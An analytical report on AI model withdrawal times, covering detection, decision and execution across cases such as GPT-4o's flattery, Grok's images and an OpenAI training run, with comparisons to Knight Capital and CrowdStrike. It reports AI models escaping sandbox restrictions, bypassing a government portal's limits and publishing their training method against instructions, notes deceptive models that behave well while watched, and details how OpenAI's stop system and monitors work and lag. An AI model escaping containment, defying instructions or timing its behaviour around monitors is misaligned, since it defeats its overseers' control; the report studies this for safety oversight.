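In these cases, the time to notice a fault varied more than the time to act on it. Grok's owners noticed its posts within hours, whereas Google took about three weeks to acknowledge the problem with Gemini's pictures. Companies took between a few hours and about two days to end the exposure once they had recognised the fault or received an order. Six cases are too few for a meaningful average, and Tay and Galactica lack the times needed for this comparison.

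GPT-4o took the longest to withdraw after the company had recognised the fault. OpenAI was replacing the model behind a service that hundreds of millions of people used, while Google and Meta could switch off a feature or a demo without replacing it. The new system prompt reduced the harm from this delay, though OpenAI has not published a measure of how much flattery it removed.

Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, reports that an AI feature in Google Earth was withdrawn a day after launch and an Instagram photo tool after a week. These figures run from launch to withdrawal, so they give an upper limit on the response time but don't show how long each company took to notice the problem, decide what to do and act. Even a partial removal can be slow. X took three weeks to stop Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and Grok's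 separate app could still do it.

### Research systems

Stopping a research model can take hours, even though it should be quicker than withdrawing a released one because there are no customers to move. At OpenAI on September 20, 2026, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes after a model in training broke its restrictions, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not. The run continued for about another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

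The response therefore took up to about two hours and 50 minutes from the start of the fault to its end, and almost nine tenths of that time came after a person had seen the alert. OpenAI spent most of the time in the GPT-4o case finding out that something was wrong, whereas here it found out almost at once and then failed to stop the model.

OpenAI has since described Control Room, the system that stops a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, every job has an identification number, which a monitor sends to Control Room when it finds a serious problem. Control Room then marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not.

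The 35-second delay comes from a cache. The software stores the result of each permission check for a short time instead of repeating the check at every request, so a job can continue briefly after it loses permission. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and wants to make the stop immediate.

Control Room also fails closed, meaning it refuses requests when it breaks down or when someone switches it off or tampers with it. This guards against failures like the one in September, when a stop that should have been automatic did not happen and the model kept running. But an ordinary breakdown could halt all of OpenAI's most advanced research until engineers repaired Control Room. OpenAI says it built the system to keep working when other systems fail, which should make such interruptions rare.

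The 35-second limit describes how the system should perform, whereas the other times in this section come from actual incidents. The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automatic monitor has decided to stop the job. If, on September 20, Control Room had worked as described and the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a stop, the model would have run for less than 19 minutes. If that person had investigated for an hour first, it would have run for well over an hour. A fast stop also doesn't make detection faster, and OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only a week later.

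Control Room does not cover OpenAI's public services. According to 凤凰网, the company says these services have a more centralised design and already have their own way to take a model offline. OpenAI has not published how long that takes.

### What the record leaves out

The public cases are probably a poor sample of all withdrawals, because a company can roll back a version without telling anyone. OpenAI had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance, so if it had noticed the flattery during the A/B test and dropped the update, the public might never have heard about the update or the flattery.

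The published record can show how long a withdrawal took after a stage had failed, but not how often stages succeed. Suppose a developer catches 19 of every 20 faults while 1% of users have the new version, and quietly restores the old one each time. The twentieth fault reaches everybody and becomes news. Someone who knew only the published cases would think the rollout failed every time, although it caught 95% of the faults.

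Companies also make smaller withdrawals that become public only by chance. Some weeks before the Fable order, the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it had done so quickly. That may be true, but nobody has published when the request was made or when access ended. The episode might have stayed private if the dispute over Fable had not drawn attention to it.

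Internal pauses can be just as hard to date. OpenAI has described in some detail why it paused its long-running model and how it changed the model before restoring access. Its account does not give the hour of the first unwanted action or of the pause, so readers cannot tell how fast the company responded.

Faults that nobody has noticed are missing from the published record, so the published times understate how long faults last. For example, ten faults might begin on the same day. Developers end five of them after one, two, three, four and five days, and the other five are still active and unnoticed a year later. The published cases average three days, but the average for all ten is already at least 184 days and will rise until developers find and end the rest.

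Even a fault that people notice may become public late. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal in June 2026, and that the authorities learned of it only in September. During those three months, a list of known incidents would have been incomplete, and no one outside the company could have known.

The starting point of a timeline can also be uncertain. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, and some testers were uneasy about the update before its release. OpenAI says the problem was clear on Sunday, and it responded with a new system prompt less than a day later. The response took longer if measured from the testers' first comments, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much longer.

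A company can make its response look faster by measuring from a late starting point, even if it does so honestly. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary safeguards immediately once it had confirmed that a way around its filters belonged to the most severe class. It also said it was creating a team to watch for reports around the clock. But the promise of immediate action applies only after confirmation, so it doesn't limit how long the company may spend deciding how severe a report is.

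Most times in the table also come from the company whose product failed, and outsiders have little to check them against. The Fable case is unusual because officials, Anthropic and Amazon all had reasons to give their own accounts. Those accounts agree closely on when the order arrived and when access ended but disagree about when the government first asked for a withdrawal. Reporters who heard only from Anthropic would have seen that Friday's events as a sudden demand, while those who heard only from the government would have seen a long refusal.

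## Whether the fastest withdrawals are fast enough

A withdrawal is fast enough if it happens before the harm becomes serious or permanent. Five days would be quick enough for a model that writes slightly untidy code, but far too slow for one that helps a thief empty bank accounts overnight.

A withdrawal can also be fast enough for some users and too late for others. Suppose a model wrongly tells people to stop taking a medicine. Most of those who follow the advice would come to serious harm after two weeks, but one in a hundred would do so within a day. A developer that takes five days to withdraw the model and warn its users would protect nearly all of them, but not those harmed within a day. The developer has to decide which of these users its plan must protect before it can say whether five days is fast enough.

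### Detection, decision and execution

The response time has three parts: noticing the fault, deciding to act, and carrying out the decision. The split below is approximate because companies published few exact times.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | About three weeks | About a day | The same day |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | About three days | Less than a day | About a day |
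| Grok's edited images, 2025–26 | At most nine days | Six more days to a first limit, 12 to a block | Still incomplete a day later |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Up to two days | About a day | Under five hours |
| OpenAI's training run, September 2026 | 12 minutes | Three minutes to acknowledge the alert, then unknown | Up to two and a half hours |

Detecting the problem was the slowest step for Gemini and GPT-4o, and OpenAI needed a week to learn of the break-in at Hugging Face. Faster tools for withdrawing a model would have helped little in these cases. If OpenAI had been able to switch every server back at once, people would have used the flattering version of GPT-4o for about four days instead of five. Noticing the flattery after one day instead of three would have saved about two days.

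With Grok, the decision took longest. The images were public and governments were already responding to them, so X had little left to discover.

In OpenAI's training run, stopping the agent took much longer than detecting the problem. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own software raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through to an outside chatbot. More than 90% of the response time came after that alert.

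OpenAI had tried to limit such delays a month earlier with a rule in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The people who want to keep a model running therefore have to provide the evidence, and they can't get more time by asking for another test. If the rule covered the September alert, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours.

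### How long it takes to notice a rare fault

A developer needs about 3/*p* uses for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in a fraction *p* of uses, because the chance of missing it in *n* uses is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. If people or monitoring software recognise only a fraction *q* of the occurrences, the developer needs about 3/(*pq*) uses for the same chance of detecting the fault.

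Take a fault that occurs once in a million uses, in a model that gets a million uses a day at full release.

| Release | Share of occurrences recognised | Time to a 95% chance of recognition | Average number of occurrences by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 3 days | 3 |
| Full | One in ten | 30 days | 30 |
| 1% stage | All | 300 days | 3 |
| 1% stage | One in ten | 3,000 days | 30 |

The last column does not depend on the size of the release. However rare the fault is, it occurs about 3/*q* times before the chance that someone has recognised it reaches 95%. A small stage therefore spreads the harm from an unrecognised fault over a longer time without reducing it. A small stage reduces the harm only after someone has recognised the fault, because the fault then occurs fewer times before the rollback is complete.

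No company would keep a model at 1% for 300 days. In a 30-day stage, the one-in-a-million fault has about a 26% chance of occurring. If people recognise one occurrence in ten, the chance that anyone notices the fault during the stage is about 3%.

Even these figures are optimistic, because a company will rarely withdraw a model over a single strange answer. If it waits for five recognised cases, the 3 in the formula becomes about 9.2, and the full release needs nine days instead of three, or 92 instead of 30. Some harms also appear only after a delay, which adds to the total. Having more users makes the fault occur sooner but doesn't shorten this delay.

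Better monitoring raises *q*. In OpenAI's research, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which read the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. If such a system raised *q* from 0.1 to 0.5, the 30 days in the example would fall to six. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, but the 30 minutes start when the monitoring first surfaces the activity, so the target doesn't limit how long a fault can go unseen before then.

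### How fast different harms happen

Bad advice does harm only when someone acts on it, which often takes a while. Someone GPT-4o encouraged to quit a job would usually take more than five days to resign, so the rollback probably came in time for many users. But OpenAI found that the update could also fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, which people can take within minutes. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had done something irreversible in those five days, that would have been 500 people, though nobody has published a real figure. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

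A sexualised image can hurt the person in it as soon as someone else sees it. At the New York Times' average of 200,000 a day, Grok was posting about 8,300 such images of women an hour. Even if X had noticed the problem, decided to act and switched the feature off within an hour, thousands of images would already have been posted. Withdrawing the feature that quickly would have protected many other people, but protecting the first ones would have required a filter that refused such requests from the start.

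### Automated intrusion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how quickly current models can break into a computer network. Its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, represents a company with good security and has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

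*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. Another proportional improvement of that size would bring the median below six hours.

The conditions behind these times favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A public user would face filters, and a company's security staff might notice the intrusion and fight it. However, many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy.

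A response that takes days is too slow for an intrusion of this kind. In the week before OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-6.2 Astra could have completed about 11 runs of median length, one after another. Fable's withdrawal, among the fastest on record for a released model, took up to four hours and 40 minutes after the order arrived. If a withdrawal took that long during the fastest run, less than 40 minutes would be left to notice the attack and decide what to do.

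OpenAI's targets for its research systems are much faster, at about an hour in total (30 minutes to issue an alert, 30 minutes to decide and 35 seconds to stop the model). At that speed, an intrusion like the fastest one would fail if monitoring picked it up in the first four hours. On a public service, the developer could block the attacker's account without withdrawing the model from everyone else, which makes the decision easier. Neither blocking the account nor withdrawing the model removes an intruder who has already stolen passwords or left a program running on the victim's computers.

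### Copying data or weights

Data can be copied before anyone has time to react. A million customer records of one kilobyte each make up one gigabyte, which a connection of one gigabit a second can carry in eight seconds, so even a stop that took 35 seconds would be too late.

Model weights are large files, so the developer has some time to stop a thief from copying them. But OpenAI's September training run continued for about 162 minutes after the agent got out, longer than the roughly two hours it takes to copy a model like Llama 3.1 405B over a one-gigabit connection. The agent only sent questions to a chatbot, and the gap it found may have been far too limited to transfer a large file, but a response that slow would not have stopped a thief with a good connection.

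Preparing to copy something out often takes longer than copying it. According to OpenAI, its long-running model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox before it published its training method on GitHub against instructions. Earlier models had given up at that step. Publishing the method took far less time. A monitor that detected the attempts to get out of the sandbox could have had most of an hour to stop the model, while one that watched for the post would have raised the alarm only after the method was public.

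### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the stockbroker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1 of that year, it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a faulty software deployment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still had a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a signal that had switched that program on. Knight had also moved the part of the old program that counted completed purchases and sales, so the program no longer stopped once an order was filled.

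The staged installation gave little protection because the new code was for a trading programme that opened only on August 1. The servers received the code on different days but apparently got their first real orders for it on the same morning. Seven handled their orders correctly, but the eighth turned its 212 orders into millions of smaller ones.

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about an error that named the old program. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed them as alerts. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up but couldn't quickly identify their source. The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading.

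The team made things worse when it tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old program then handled those servers' orders too. In effect, Knight rolled back to the faulty version because it had misunderstood which one was at fault. Disconnecting the system would have worked without a correct diagnosis, but the SEC found that Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do that.

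An automatic limit could have stopped the trading much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to anything that stopped trading. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion. At a steady pace, the total would have passed $2 million in about a second.

Stopping the orders also did not cancel the trades Knight had already made, and it had to get out of its positions at a loss. An AI agent that buys shares or signs contracts could likewise leave its user with obligations that remain after the developer has withdrawn the model, even if the fault lasted only minutes.

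### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running Falcon, its security software for companies. The update had 21 data fields where the software expected 20, which made the computers crash. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gives the release time as 04:09 UTC and the reversal time as 05:27 UTC. Detecting the problem, deciding to reverse the update and reversing it took 78 minutes in total, less than any withdrawal of a released AI model in the table.

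Reversing the CrowdStrike update protected computers that connected after 05:27, but it was still too slow for those that had already received the update, and it did not repair them. Microsoft estimated that there were 8.5 million of these computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Many crashed again each time they restarted. *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024), from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes a workaround that people had to carry out by hand.

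Many Windows machines were back online within hours, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22. By July 29, about 99% of the usual number were online. Reaching that level took nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long as reversing the update.

A small first stage would have been far more useful here than a faster reversal. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage the smaller, frequent updates that help the software recognise new kinds of attack. Four earlier updates to the same file had worked. Because a crash is so obvious, a first stage of 1% would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, after crashing at most 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company has since added stages for these updates and given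 customers more control over when they arrive.

The CrowdStrike case is a strong example of how staging can protect people whom withdrawal cannot. The company withdrew the update quickly, but that didn't help the computers that had already received it.

The same thing could happen with an AI agent that works on customers' computers. Suppose a new version deletes a file that a computer needs to start. The developer can stop the agent everywhere in 35 seconds, but can't use it to restore the file, because the agent no longer runs on the damaged computers.

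### Faults that avoid notice

Most faults on record were easy to see, such as Tay's racist posts, Gemini's images of German soldiers, and offices full of crashed computers. Nobody was trying to hide them, yet companies took days or weeks to recognise some of them. A time estimate based on these cases will probably be too short for subtle faults, and much too short for faults that someone is hiding.

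A hidden fault has a small *q* in the detection formula. If people recognise only one occurrence in 1,000, a fault that occurs once a day at full release takes about 3,000 days to find with 95% probability. OpenAI's week-long delay after the Hugging Face break-in may be a better guide to concealed faults than the GPT-4o case, but it is only one case, and the victim was a technology company with its own security staff.

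The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same, which may be false if someone is choosing when the fault occurs. An attacker who discovers a weakness during a 1% stage may save it for the full release, when it will be more useful. O'Brien and colleagues raise the possibility that a deceptive model could recognise when people are monitoring it and behave well until it can avoid them. In both cases *p* is close to zero during the stage, so a longer stage would reveal little.

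More monitoring helps, but it may flag more sessions than staff can examine. If a monitor checks a million sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff have 1,000 false alarms a day to review. A developer can use automated investigators to review most flagged sessions, as OpenAI does, but it then depends on them to recognise a fault that may be new to them.

### What faster stops can change

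Future withdrawals may also be faster than past ones. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's monitors can now pause a research job without waiting for a person if the risk is high enough. If a monitor had done so when it raised the September alert, and OpenAI's 35-second limit had held, the response would have taken less than 13 minutes instead of 162.

About 95% of those 13 minutes would have been detection, so any further progress would have to come from noticing faults sooner.

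Lawmakers have focused on the ability to stop a system. Stan reports that a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. On September 18, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state officials to move forward on a kill switch for the most advanced models and check regularly that it works. The regular checks are sensible, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed two days later. But experts quoted by Bloomberg doubted that a switch would be enough, partly because large models run in data centres around the world that their developers may not fully control.

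People have more time to decide when harms develop slowly. Suppose a model writes code with a security flaw, and attackers typically take six months to find such flaws. The developer could take a month to notice the problem, a week to confirm it and another month to help customers repair their software, and still finish well before most attacks. The flaw is in the code from the first day, so a reviewer can find it before it does any damage.

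Other slow harms, such as a gradual loss of skills among doctors, leave no such evidence. Hospitals may not notice until the doctors have to work without the model, when the harm is already serious. A slow harm therefore leaves enough time to withdraw the model only if someone can detect the harm early.

### Which harms withdrawal can handle

Withdrawing a model within a few days is usually fast enough when users can easily see the fault and its effects are mild or repairable, as with rudeness or mistakes on invoices. Companies have managed this several times, which is good reason to rely on withdrawal for such faults, provided the developer is the one serving the model.

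Withdrawing a model that flatters users or gives other bad advice helps most of them but may come too late for people in a crisis. Developers should test for these faults before release and add extra safeguards to conversations about health or self-harm, rather than rely on a rollback to protect those people.

Developers have to rely mainly on prevention to protect against deaths, published intimate images, stolen data and weights, and fast intrusions. They also have to rely on it for faults that someone is hiding, because they may not learn of them for years. In these cases a developer needs strong evidence of safety before each stage, and safeguards that work before the harmful action. A developer should not widen access on the assumption that withdrawal will protect the first victim, though it can still protect later ones.

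A developer can also make a response fast enough by slowing the harm. At one megabyte a second, copying the million customer records would take about 17 minutes instead of eight seconds. If a monitor noticed the copying early, a stop that takes 35 seconds could then protect most of the records. An agent could also move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them, or hold large payments for 24 hours before sending them. If a fault then took six hours to detect and stop, the user could still cancel every held payment.

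These delays hold up urgent payments, and people will switch off a safeguard that annoys them. The delays also need to be longer than the developer's response time, as measured in rehearsals and past incidents. A 24-hour hold would have been too short for a fault that took as long to notice as GPT-4o's.
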